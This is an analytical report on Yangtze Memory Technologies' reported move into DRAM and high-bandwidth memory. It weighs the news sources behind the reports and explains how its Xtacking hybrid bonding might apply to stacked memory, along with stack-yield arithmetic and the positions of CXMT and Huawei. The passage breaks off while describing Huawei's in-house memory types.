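# YMTC's reported move into high-bandwidth memory and the role of Xtacking hybrid bonding

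## What YMTC is reported to be planning

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's largest maker of flash memory, the chips that store files in phones, laptops and data centres. It began in Wuhan in July 2016 and has its factories there. In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 14 percent of the world's flash, behind Samsung (25 percent) and SK Hynix (22 percent), according to Counterpoint Research figures in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026).

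Since September 2025, journalists have been reporting that YMTC wants to make DRAM as well as flash memory, and that its plans extend to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. YMTC has not answered their questions about it. Some accounts infer that YMTC is about to become an HBM maker because it already bonds wafers together to make its flash, and future HBM may need that sort of bonding. Some of the sourcing is good, but some is inference, and a couple of the most repeated details come from articles that blended or misread earlier ones.

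### Flash, DRAM and the HBM stack

DRAM is a computer's fast working memory. Each cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip must keep refreshing it, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. NAND flash, YMTC's main product, traps charge behind an insulator, where it stays for years without power. It is slower than DRAM and much cheaper per bit. Making the two requires many of the same machines, but the cells are different enough that a good flash maker can't simply start making DRAM.

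YMTC makes its flash memory by a method it calls Xtacking. It builds the memory cells on one wafer (a silicon disc on which many chips are made at once) and the control circuits on another, then joins the two by hybrid bonding, which connects insulator to insulator and copper to copper without solder.

HBM also uses DRAM cells, but in a different arrangement. The maker thins DRAM dies (a die is one chip's worth of circuitry, cut from a wafer) and stacks them on a base die, which connects them to the processor. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the thinned dies, and tiny solder contacts called microbumps usually join each die to the next. In HBM4, the newest generation, a stack can hold up to 16 memory dies and has to fit within 775 micrometres, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*.

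HBM is worth this trouble because it has far more data lines than ordinary memory. A DDR5 module has 64 data lines, each making 6.4 billion one-bit transfers a second. At eight bits to a byte, that is 64 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 51.2 gigabytes a second. One HBM4 stack has 2,048 lines running at up to 8 billion bits a second, or 2,048 gigabytes a second in total. The stack therefore moves up to 40 times as much data, though each line is only a quarter faster. A circuit board can't carry 2,048 lines to a chip because its wires are too wide and too far apart, so chipmakers put the memory inside the processor's package, on a slab of silicon with much finer wiring. AI chips need this bandwidth because they constantly read enormous tables of numbers from memory and sit idle when the data is late.

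Samsung, SK Hynix and the American firm Micron make most of the world's HBM, and in December 2024 the United States used export controls to cut China's access to it.

An HBM maker needs good DRAM dies, a suitable base die, and the ability to put TSVs through the dies and stack them without ruining any. A company can have some of these and buy the rest. Much of the disagreement about YMTC is about which of them it would supply.

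### The reports of 2024 and 2025

The group's interest in HBM predates the 2025 reports. Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (XMC), a contract chipmaker controlled by YMTC, also helps produce YMTC's flash. In May 2024 TechNode relayed a Reuters report on documents in Qichacha, a Chinese corporate database. The documents showed that XMC had begun building a factory that February, with a planned capacity of 3,000 HBM wafers a month. Anton Shilov wrote in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese foundry XMC aims to produce HBM memory* that the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes had found the same figure in XMC's invitations to bid, along with a plan to buy 16 sets of equipment.

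The evidence for XMC's plan is some of the firmest because it comes from documents rather than anonymous sources. But it shows only what XMC hoped to build, and the planned capacity is small compared with that of YMTC's two flash factories, which could process 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. Shilov also found it odd that XMC, unlike YMTC, did not belong to JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, and so had no formal access to the HBM specifications.

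On 1 September 2025, ZDNet Korea reported that YMTC might invest in DRAM research equipment by the end of that year. An unnamed industry insider said YMTC was discussing orders for equipment to develop DRAM for HBM. The article also reported that YMTC was working on HBM with ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, citing Choi Jeong-dong, a senior vice president at TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them. Choi described a plan under which CXMT would provide the DRAM and YMTC the hybrid bonding, probably for a later generation of HBM.

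Choi is the only named person in any of the 2025 reports who connects YMTC's bonding to HBM. Choi began the remark with "I understand that" and described the plan as something the companies were attempting. Choi works for neither company, so this is an informed outsider's account of a negotiation. It is some evidence of a plan, but nobody has published a contract or a joint product.

A day later, Taipei-based DigiTimes published *China's YMTC moves into DRAM, teams with CXMT to target HBM market*, citing "industry sources". Given the timing and the near-identical claims, it could easily be repeating the information reported in Seoul rather than independently confirming it.

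Most later coverage relies on the Reuters report that Pan and Potkin published on 25 September 2025. Three people with knowledge of the matter told them that YMTC was planning to make DRAM, including the advanced kinds used in AI chipsets. Two of them said YMTC was developing TSVs, which HBM makers use to stack DRAM. Only one said YMTC was considering using part of a new Wuhan factory for DRAM. YMTC had set up a company for that factory earlier that month, with registered capital of 20.7 billion yuan ($2.9 billion). Reuters could not establish how big the factory would be or how much of it would be used for DRAM, and YMTC did not respond to a request for comment.

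Pan and Potkin did not name a partner, a date for YMTC's first HBM chip, or the generation of HBM it was aiming at. They did not mention Xtacking or hybrid bonding either. The stacking technology they did name, the TSV, differs from the wafer bonding that YMTC is known for. They also described CXMT, which had been reported as YMTC's collaborator three weeks earlier, as its "main rival". Both descriptions could be true, since rivals sometimes divide work between them, but the Reuters report does not support claims of a YMTC–CXMT partnership or an HBM plan built on Xtacking.

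In another DigiTimes article in October, *YMTC eyes HBM market entry to disrupt top three*, Chen and Kuo reported that YMTC was preparing to enter the HBM market and anticipating a technological breakthrough.

### Where "half of the third fab" comes from

Forecasts for YMTC differed considerably in early 2026. The highlights of market-research firm TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), which summarised the state of Chinese HBM on 20 January, covered CXMT and a smaller DRAM maker, JHICC, but did not mention YMTC. In the same month, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* expressed "little doubt" that companies like CXMT and XMC/YMTC could reach volume production of HBM3, two generations behind HBM4, in 2026 or 2027. It based this confidence on the whole Chinese chip industry's progress over twenty years, which is very weak evidence about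 YMTC in particular.

In early February, Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* carried the most specific claim so far. Sources "briefed on the matter" said YMTC had decided to give 50 percent of its third factory's capacity to DRAM and would work with "another local memory assembler", which they did not name, to build HBM. Three people said YMTC had also finished developing its own DRAM products. One person at a YMTC supplier said the work had started more than two years before, which would put its start at about the time of XMC's HBM project. The same person thought it "only a matter of time" before YMTC made good DRAM and HBM. A supplier is well placed to know, but also has a reason to be optimistic about a customer's expansion.

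Nikkei Asia is the earliest traceable source of the 50 percent figure, though DigiTimes may have reported it at the same time. On 3 February, DigiTimes published Han's *YMTC enters LPDDR5 battlefield as China leans on it*, about YMTC's move into LPDDR5, a low-power DRAM for phones. Members of a defence forum were soon discussing both outlets. The opening post of *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, by Wahid145, tphuang and tokenanalyst, credits DigiTimes with the claim about half the factory, but a forum post can't establish which outlet reported it first.

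The summaries introduced errors. Luke James wrote in Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output* that YMTC was expected to focus on assembly and HBM integration instead of competing with CXMT on DRAM technology. Nikkei Asia reported nearly the opposite, that YMTC has its own DRAM and the unnamed partner is the assembler. James's version is not independent support for the idea that YMTC is a bonding specialist, although it reads that way.

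Reuters published a more cautious account on 14 April. YMTC was planning two factories in addition to the third, and two sources said that some capacity at all three would go to DRAM. The amount would depend on YMTC's progress in developing the chips. YMTC had sent samples of low-power DRAM to clients, and their feedback, expected by the end of the year, would inform its decisions on production.

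James also covered this report, in Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*, and put the 50 percent figure directly after the Reuters material on samples without citing a separate source, so a reader would naturally attribute it to Reuters. Evertiq's *YMTC plans new fabs to boost capacity amid rising US-China tensions* (2026) summarizes the same report without the figure. The figure is also hard to reconcile with what the Reuters sources said, since a company that had already decided on half would not still need to see how its samples perform. The plan may have become less firm between February and April, or Nikkei Asia's sources may have mistaken a target for a decision. It seems safer to treat the share as undecided, because the April version is more recent and better fits a firm with no DRAM on sale.

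### How many wafers

According to the Reuters sources, YMTC's two existing factories handle about 200,000 wafers a month in total. Other estimates differ considerably. Morgan Stanley expected YMTC to add 65,000 a month in 2025 to the 160,000 it had at the end of 2024, while the Chinese trade site eefocus, in a September 2025 article summarised by TrendForce, put the figure at only about 130,000. Each of the three new factories would handle 100,000 a month when fully running, bringing YMTC's total to around half a million. The first of them, YMTC's third factory overall, was due to start up late in 2026 and reach 50,000 a month by 2027. DigiTimes noted that Reuters could not determine when or where YMTC would build the other two.

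If half of the third factory went to DRAM, it would have capacity for 25,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2027 and 50,000 when complete. Even the larger figure is only about a seventh of the roughly 350,000 wafers a month that CXMT would have capacity for by the end of 2026, according to a Citrini Research model described in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. Citrini also believed that Beijing was pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two other firms.

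None of these are HBM wafers. Coverage from the rest of 2026 added little about YMTC's role in HBM. The Korean outlet Digital Today listed XMC, YMTC and the packaging company JCET among the firms joining an effort to build a domestic HBM supply chain, without saying what each would do. In September, headlines in DigiTimes' *News tagged YMTC* (2026) described China's memory makers as gaining ground in low-power DRAM and advanced flash, "with HBM still the test". A DigiTimes commentary from the same month described a national strategy with three prongs, CXMT, YMTC and XMC. On 25 November, the standfirst to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) stated that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. None of this coverage reports a customer testing an HBM stack from YMTC, whereas the company had sent out low-power DRAM samples by April.

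### What the parent company told investors

In August 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted a listing application from CCSH, YMTC's parent. A company can be held liable for what its prospectus says, so this document should carry more weight than anonymous sources. CCSH wants to raise 33 billion yuan ($4.9 billion). Of that, 20.8 billion would upgrade production lines and 12.2 billion would fund research and development, "including newer generations of NAND chips and faster storage products" (Baptista, 2026, for Reuters). According to Chinese press reports gathered in TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026), the 20.8 billion is for improving existing processes, yields (the share of chips that work) and capacity. Neither article mentions DRAM, HBM or bonding among the uses of the money.

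On its face, this is a plan for a flash company, but it does not rule out a DRAM programme. The word "including" allows for other research, and a short news article omits most of what is in a prospectus. CCSH also made a net profit of 33.38 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026, slightly more than it hopes to raise from the listing, so it could fund a DRAM programme from its profits without ever naming it as a use of the proceeds.

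According to the same figures, YMTC's average flash price in that quarter was 173 percent above the 2025 average, and its gross margin on flash was nearly 79 percent. YMTC would give up flash sales that could have earned that margin if it moved wafers to DRAM or to HBM, which it has never sold.

### Three readings

People who follow YMTC have drawn at least three different conclusions from this record.

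One possibility is that YMTC will become an HBM maker in its own right. Reuters's sources mentioned DRAM for AI chipsets and TSV work, Nikkei Asia's sources said YMTC had finished developing its own DRAM, and XMC was building an HBM factory as early as 2024. YMTC has buyers because foreign HBM is cut off, and its record profits give it the money.

Others expect YMTC to bond and stack DRAM made by another company. YMTC already bonds millions of wafers for its flash, but its own DRAM has barely reached customers. Under this arrangement, which Choi described, it would sell what it does best and leave the DRAM to CXMT, which has years of experience making it.

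YMTC may make ordinary DRAM alongside its flash, with HBM remaining marginal. Low-power DRAM is the only new product it has sent to clients, and its parent's stated spending is mostly on flash. At current prices for ordinary memory, YMTC has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM, which is harder to make.

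## Whether Xtacking experience carries over to HBM

YMTC can join wafers of memory cells to wafers of circuits by hybrid bonding at very large scale, which is difficult. That skill is of little use for the HBM that Chinese AI-chip designers are short of now, because HBM makers still stack their dies with solder. It could be much more useful for taller stacks later in the decade, and it may be most useful in products other than HBM.

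### How hybrid bonding works

Each of the two wafers has a surface of silicon oxide, an insulator, dotted with copper pads. The chipmaker polishes both surfaces until the oxide is almost perfectly flat and the copper sits a few nanometres below it. A plasma treatment then activates the oxide so that it will stick on contact. A machine lines up the pads on the two wafers and presses the wafers together. The oxide surfaces stick, but a tiny gap remains between the copper pads. Finally, the chipmaker heats the wafers. Copper expands more than oxide, so the pads close the gap and fuse.

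Polishing is the delicate part, because the pads never meet if the copper ends up too low, and copper that is too high holds the oxide surfaces apart. A speck of dust can also keep the wafers apart over an area much wider than the speck.

Camera makers adopted hybrid bonding before memory makers did. *Second Generation Small Pixel Technology Using Hybrid Bond Stacking*, a paper on OmniVision's camera chips, says the main reason is that one step joins the wafers both physically and electrically, with contacts that take up none of the space TSVs need. The contacts can also sit much closer together than microbumps. *M3D-FLOW* (2026), a design study for an AI chip with stacked memory, gives a spacing of 1 to 3 micrometres and up to 110,000 contacts per square millimetre. Microbumps at a typical spacing of 40 micrometres would give about 625 per square millimetre.

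Chipmakers can bond whole wafers or single dies. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, they join two complete wafers and then cut them up, so a bad die can end up bonded to a good one. In die-to-wafer bonding, they cut and test the dies first and place only the working ones. The industry has more experience with bonding whole wafers, which are also easier to keep clean and align because cutting dies creates debris and a machine must then place each one separately with great precision.

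### One bond per flash chip

Xtacking is wafer-to-wafer bonding. According to YMTC's *About Xtacking®*, billions of metal contacts connect the cell wafer to the circuit wafer in a single step. By the company's figures, the circuits would otherwise take up 20 to 30 percent of the chip's area, and probably more than half in flash with 128 or more layers. Making the two wafers in parallel also shortens manufacturing time by a fifth.

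YMTC's first flash chip, with 32 layers of cells, did not use two-wafer bonding. TechInsights' *Brief View the YMTC Xtacking4.0 Technology* traces the technique through every generation from the second to the fifth. YMTC's chairman and two of its senior engineers reviewed these generations in a paper that 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026) summarised. Xtacking 1.0 reached volume production in 2019 with 64 layers. Version 2.0 reached 128 layers by building the cells in two decks, and version 3.0 brought signals and power out through the back of the wafer as the layer count rose to 232. Version 4.0 changed the contacts and the wiring that selects cells.

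TechInsights' *YMTC's New Xtacking4.0* describes a 160-layer version of that last generation, which the firm found in a consumer solid-state drive. Choe (2025), in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, added a 267-layer chip. (Choe is the TechInsights executive whom ZDNet Korea quoted, as Choi, on YMTC's HBM plans.)

YMTC deposits the layers of its 267-layer chip on a single wafer and etches holes down through them, rather than bonding the layers together. The chip still has one hybrid bond, as the 64-layer chip did.

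### The case that the skill carries over

YMTC has been making that one bond in volume for about seven years, on wafers it sells at a profit. Choe's slides list the problems such a producer has to solve: alignment, mechanical stress, uneven polishing, voids and dirt. A firm bonding DRAM wafers would face all of these problems, which YMTC's engineers have already had to deal with in production.

YMTC also has many hybrid-bonding patents. The patent-analysis firm KnowMade counted 119 that YMTC had disclosed between 2017 and January 2024, against 83 for Samsung and 11 for SK Hynix. According to KnowMade's *YMTC's Hybrid Bonding Patents* (2025), YMTC's patents cover plasma treatment, sensors that detect misalignment, pressure during heating, and buried layers that help stop wafer thinning at the right depth. Some describe bonded DRAM. YMTC built on basic patents that it first licensed from the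 American firm Xperi, whose business is now called Adeia.

A patent count is a poor measure of skill, and a rival's willingness to pay for a licence is better evidence. In 2025 ZDNet Korea reported that Samsung had agreed to license YMTC's bonding patents because it would struggle to design around them. TrendForce's *China's YMTC Dominates Hybrid Bonding Patents, Pressuring South Korean Memory Giants Samsung* (2025) repeated both the licensing report and KnowMade's patent count, so articles that cite the two together often go back to the same newspaper. Samsung reportedly wanted the licence for its next flash chips, not for HBM. The licence may give YMTC bargaining power over other memory makers, but it does not show that YMTC can stack DRAM.

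Hybrid bonding offers technical gains for HBM. In a 16-high stack, which has 17 dies including the base die, the 775-micrometre height limit leaves about 45 micrometres for each die and the joint beside it. At 20-high it would leave 37. Hybrid bonding removes the solder and the filler around it, so the maker can use that height for silicon. 钛媒体's *HBM正在被重新定义*, an account of the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, reports that hybrid bonding makes memory dies 24 percent thicker and thermal resistance 35 percent lower than with SK Hynix's present method, and allows TSVs less than 18 micrometres apart. The lower thermal resistance may matter most, since heat from the base die has to pass through every DRAM die to reach the cooler.

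### DRAM that XMC has already bonded

The best evidence that Xtacking experience carries over to HBM is that XMC, the contract chipmaker in YMTC's group, has bonded DRAM for Xi'an UniIC, a memory chip designer. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2020) described the first version of this bonded DRAM at IEDM, a leading conference on chip devices. They made a DRAM wafer and a logic wafer separately and joined them face to face. XMC later announced that it had put two processors with this memory into mass production.

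At least one chip of this kind reached the market, in the Jasminer X4, a cryptocurrency-mining machine. TechInsights took its processor apart and identified a UniIC memory die, the subject of its *SunLune Technology P3J706-01 (Jasminer X4 ASIC) Stacked Embedded DRAM (SeDRAM) Memory Floorplan*. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-technology firm MonolithIC 3D, relayed TechInsights' view that this was the industry's first use of hybrid bonding with DRAM. The logic die was made on an old XMC process of the 40/45-nanometre class.

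Wang, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *A True Process-Heterogeneous Stacked Embedded DRAM Structure Based on Wafer-Level Hybrid Bonding*, compared UniIC's memory with two Korean HBM designs:

| | HBM2E | HBM3 | UniIC's bonded DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Microbump | Microbump | Hybrid bond |
| Data lines | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Speed per line (megabits a second) | 4,096 | 7,168 | 266 |
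| Capacity (gigabits) | 128 | 192 | 4 |
| Bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 512 | 896 | 136 |
| Bandwidth per gigabit | 4 | 4.7 | 34 |

UniIC used four times as many data lines as HBM3 and ran each one slowly, which saves energy. On the paper's scale, its memory needed less than a quarter as much energy as HBM3. The last row overstates its advantage, however, because HBM3 shares its data lines among 12 memory dies, which lowers its bandwidth per gigabit. HBM3 also holds 48 times as much data, and an AI chip that has to store a large model needs capacity as well as bandwidth.

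The group's later paper, *A 135 GBps/Gbit 0.66 pJ/bit Stacked Embedded DRAM with Multilayer Arrays* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), describes several layers of DRAM connected by hybrid bonds and small TSVs, with four times the earlier bandwidth per gigabit. This structure is much closer to HBM than anything in YMTC's flash. Peng Sun, XMC's chief operating officer at the time of the UniIC announcement, co-wrote the paper.

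This record supports the view that YMTC's group could be a bonding supplier, because XMC has already bonded another firm's DRAM. It is weaker evidence that YMTC could make HBM itself, since UniIC supplied the DRAM design and the known products are small, specialised chips.

### What flash has not prepared YMTC for

An eight-high HBM stack has eight joints where an Xtacking chip has one, and making the extra seven involves more than repeating the first bond. For each DRAM wafer added to the stack, the maker grinds away most of the wafer's silicon, exposes or creates the TSVs, polishes the new surface and forms copper pads before the next wafer goes on. Any bow or unevenness carries into the next bond. Each round of heating also reaches all the DRAM below, and DRAM cells hold so little charge that slight damage can make them leak too fast.

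Engineers at the Japanese firm SAIMEMORY stacked eight whole DRAM wafers on a logic wafer and left only about 3 micrometres of silicon in each DRAM wafer, according to the VLSI Symposium (2026). They joined the wafers insulator to insulator and made the vertical connections afterwards, rather than using hybrid bonds. TrendForce names Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC as partners in the work. It was a demonstration, which can succeed at a yield too low for commercial production.

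YMTC's production experience is all with whole wafers. Most work on hybrid-bonded HBM places single dies instead, according to Chip Scale Review (2024). YMTC's engineers would know the chemistry, but they would still have to learn to keep cut dies clean and place them quickly.

YMTC is also new to DRAM itself. Even perfect bonding can't make a good HBM stack from poor DRAM dies, and making flash gives a company no experience in building the billions of matching capacitors that DRAM requires.

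### The leading makers keep postponing it

HBM3, HBM3E and the HBM4 now in volume production all use microbumps, and a Chinese company making its first HBM can do the same. It would need TSVs, thin dies and precise soldering, and Xtacking has given YMTC little practice in any of them.

The three leading makers have repeatedly put off the move to hybrid bonding. SK Hynix has been the clearest about timing. Jaesik Lee, a vice president for packaging at its American arm, told Hot Chips in August 2026 that the company did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, the successor to HBM4. That makes HBM5 the earliest candidate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. The following month, Lee's colleague Kim Ji-hoon said the technology would need a yield of 90 to 98 percent and a working life of three to five years, as 헤럴드경제's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026) reported.

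Samsung committed in May 2025 to using hybrid bonding in HBM4. JEDEC then raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, which let makers build taller stacks with solder. By July 2026, industry sources expected both Samsung and SK Hynix to take longer than planned, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* (Wang, 2026). Samsung's date is therefore less certain than SK Hynix's.

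Micron gave no date at Hot Chips. According to 许 in *Hot Chips深度*, the company's engineers considered 16-high stacks feasible but saw many unsolved problems at 20-high, including heat, mechanical strength and yield.

HBM5 looks like the best guess for when the industry as a whole will adopt hybrid bonding, though that could slip. In *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, Chiang (2026) named the obstacles as the heating step, polishing that hollows out the copper, and cost. Industry groups are also discussing a height limit of 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-high stacks, which would again let manufacturers put off replacing solder.

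Chinese firms don't have to follow this schedule. *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026) reports that Huawei is due to present a custom HBM with five-layer wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding in February 2027, at a conference that accepts only designs their makers have built and measured in silicon. A chip designer who controls both the processor and the memory can ignore the standard, so bonding skill could become useful in China before HBM5 arrives. But moving early would be risky while the leading makers are still struggling with yield.

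### Why yield gets worse with height

A simple calculation shows why single dies appeal to HBM makers. Suppose that 90 percent of DRAM dies work, that each bond succeeds 98 percent of the time, and that the base die is always perfect. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from YMTC. With wafer-to-wafer bonding, an eight-high stack works only if all eight dies and all eight bonds are good:

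0.9⁸ × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.43 × 0.85 ≈ 0.37

About 37 percent of finished stacks would work. If the maker tested the dies first and used only good ones, the first term would disappear and the yield would be 85 percent. Here is the same sum for other heights:

| Working stacks | 1 DRAM layer | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-to-wafer, 90% die yield | 88% | 37% | 13% |
| Wafer-to-wafer, 99% die yield | 97% | 79% | 62% |
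| Tested good dies only | 98% | 85% | 72% |

The one-layer column roughly describes YMTC's position in flash, where the convenience of bonding whole wafers easily outweighs the yield loss. At 16 layers, where HBM makers start to want hybrid bonding, the same method wastes most of the output unless the DRAM yield is very high.

Repair can raise the yield of a stack considerably. DRAM designers include spare rows and columns, and the factory tests each die and switches in spares for the faulty ones. If that lifts die yield from 90 to 99 percent before bonding, the yield of an eight-high stack rises from 37 to 79 percent. Designers can also add spare vertical connections so that signals can bypass bad contacts. If these raised the success rate of each bond to 99.5 percent, stack yield would reach about 89 percent. Testing the bonds matters for the same reason, and UniIC's engineers developed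 a fast test for theirs.

Spares can't fix a die with a failed power supply or a large void in the bond. But the formula treats defects as independent, and bad dies often cluster near the edge of a wafer. When they line up from one wafer to the next, fewer good dies are wasted than the formula gives.

Very little public evidence shows how good YMTC's own bonds are. 虎嗅网's *存储战争HBF战线开打，中国长江存储能上桌吗？* (2026) put the yield of YMTC's newest flash above 90 percent without giving a source. If that figure is right, bonding must succeed at least 90 percent of the time, because a flash chip with a failed bond is useless. But eight bonds at 90 percent would leave only 43 percent of stacks working, even with perfect dies. If SK Hynix's minimum of 90 percent applies to finished stacks, a 20-high stack would need each bond to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time. YMTC may well achieve that, but its success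 in flash doesn't prove that it can.

### Vertical-transistor DRAM

Xtacking may be a better match for a new kind of ordinary DRAM. Engineers measure a memory cell's area in units of F², where F is roughly the width of the smallest feature a factory can print. The usual DRAM cell takes up 6F². In the new design, the transistor stands upright, with its wiring underneath and the capacitor on top, so the cell needs 4F², a third less area for the same F.

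The maker can build these cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then join the two whole wafers in a single bonding step, much as YMTC does with its flash. According to 李, SK Hynix is due in February 2027 to present a DDR5 chip built this way, and CXMT will show one that also combines vertical transistors with wafer bonding. In 2025, Choe forecast that 4F² DRAM would be in mass production by 2030.

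YMTC's patents include vertical transistors and a DRAM design that puts the capacitors and the control circuits on separate wafers. Patents cost much less than factories, so these are evidence of interest more than of a product. Still, they are better support for the view that YMTC will make ordinary DRAM than any argument about tall HBM stacks is. The designs could help YMTC become an HBM maker later, because denser DRAM dies make better HBM. The patents give less support to the theory that YMTC will be a bonding supplier, since CXMT is developing the technique itself.

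### High-bandwidth flash

YMTC could also sell memory for AI chips without making DRAM. High-bandwidth flash is structured like HBM but uses flash dies instead of DRAM. 赵 reports in *闪迪新专利曝光* that SanDisk, which is developing it, expects bandwidth close to HBM's and 8 to 16 times the capacity for the same cost, up to 4 terabytes a stack. Flash responds more slowly than DRAM, so high-bandwidth flash would work alongside HBM and suits large amounts of data that the processor mostly reads, such as a model's weights.

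SK Hynix and SanDisk published a standard for high-bandwidth flash in August 2026. The paper by YMTC's leaders presents this memory as a possible next use for Xtacking, and the parent company's prospectus discusses it in its industry analysis. YMTC is already developing a version, according to the 虎嗅网 article that gave its flash yield. The article also reported that US controls keep YMTC from buying key machines for flash with more than 300 layers, and that Nvidia, the largest buyer of AI memory, had not committed to the product.

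High-bandwidth flash has an advantage over HBM for YMTC because the company already makes the flash. It would still have to learn to use TSVs and stack many dies, so some of the TSV work that Reuters's sources described could serve either product. If high-bandwidth flash finds buyers, YMTC could have its bonding engineers work on AI memory while HBM remains a secondary project.

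## What CXMT and Huawei would gain or lose

CXMT has spent ten years learning to make DRAM, and YMTC has bonded wafers in volume for about seven. Tall HBM stacks will probably need both skills, so people understandably expect the two companies to work together. Neither would then have to learn the other's speciality from scratch, at a time when Chinese AI-chip designers can't get enough memory.

### The reported partnership

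Most reports of a partnership date from September 2025, and they disagree about who would do what. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production*, citing DigiTimes, described YMTC as "exploring" a partnership in which it would contribute bonding expertise. That matches what Choi told ZDNet Korea. But Zuhair, in *China’s YMTC Reportedly Set to Enter the DRAM Segment*, cited ZDNet Korea as reporting the opposite, that CXMT would provide the hybrid bonding, which is probably a misreading.

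None of this coverage quotes either company confirming a deal. Fudzilla (2025) called the tie-up "industry chatter", which seems about right.

Reuters's description of CXMT and YMTC as rivals seems more accurate now, because YMTC has since sent low-power DRAM samples to customers. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, calculated from CXMT's filings that ordinary and low-power DRAM brought in about 99 percent of its 2025 revenue. YMTC's first DRAM product would therefore compete with nearly everything CXMT sells, and CXMT would be helping a competitor if it taught YMTC to make DRAM.

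It would be less risky for CXMT to sell finished DRAM wafers to YMTC for stacking. But CXMT would have to divert those wafers from ordinary DRAM, which made up almost all of its sales in the first quarter of 2026, when its operating margin was about 70 percent.

### CXMT's own HBM

CXMT also needs a partner less than it did in September 2025, when the most advanced HBM it reportedly made was HBM2. A month later, Han and Li reported in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei. The HBM3 product then ran late. CXMT had aimed to launch it in the first half of 2026 but had not placed any orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

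Its HBM3E, a generation further on, has made more visible progress. In August 2026 The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* named two companies that were testing it, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. (Risk production means running wafers before the process is fully proven.)

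On 28 October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relayed that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing and would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. CXMT had sent customers two versions, one of them an update meant to improve the yield, and expected to begin limited production within two months.

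Popa's account doesn't make clear whether the yield refers to DRAM dies or finished stacks. Either way, YMTC could do little to improve it. If the dies are bad, CXMT knows far more about making DRAM than YMTC does. If CXMT is losing stacks during assembly, the likely causes are thinning, TSVs and soldering, and YMTC has little practice with them.

Morgan Stanley was more optimistic. According to 凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), published on 5 December, the bank said CXMT had begun volume production of HBM3E in November at a yield of 40 percent and would reach 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027. The article adds that Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly started at 10 to 20 percent in 2024. The improvement since October could reflect CXMT's updated design or a different way of counting. 凤凰网 also does not say whether the 40 percent refers to dies or stacks.

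This seems to contradict Downing, who reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. The disagreement may be mostly about the word "volume". A production line that started in November would have finished few stacks by the 25th, and Reuters's source expected only limited production by the end of the year. Most likely, CXMT has started regular production but makes too little to ease the shortage.

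### CXMT's own bonding

CXMT is also testing wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding on a pilot line in Hefei, according to a Korea Economic Daily report relayed in ChinaTechNews' *CXMT Could Give Apple One More Reason To Pursue A DRAM Partnership* (2026). CXMT aims to mass-produce denser DRAM with older lithography machines. In *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, Sohail (2026) linked the company's interest in custom stacked DRAM to US controls on HBM equipment.

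赵 reported that in October 2026 CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said the company expected to launch a DDR5 server module with 4F² cells and hybrid bonding by the end of the year. Servers are a demanding place to introduce a new kind of cell because they run day and night and have to work with processors and circuit boards from many companies. According to 李, the DDR5 chip that CXMT is due to present in February 2027 holds 32 gigabits and runs at 9.2 billion bits a second on each data line.

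An announced launch date doesn't show that CXMT can make these modules at a good yield, and bonding two wafers is much easier than bonding nine. Even so, CXMT clearly isn't waiting for YMTC to supply the technique. CXMT might still want to license YMTC's bonding patents, as Samsung reportedly did, but it could do that without making HBM with YMTC.

### What Huawei has announced

In September 2025 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced two kinds of in-house high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950 generation of Huawei's AI chips, according to 每经网's *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (2026). The cheaper kind, HiBL 1.0, is for recommendation systems and for prefill, when a language model processes the user's prompt. HiZQ 2.0 is for training and for decoding, when the model writes its answer and must repeatedly read its weights from memory.

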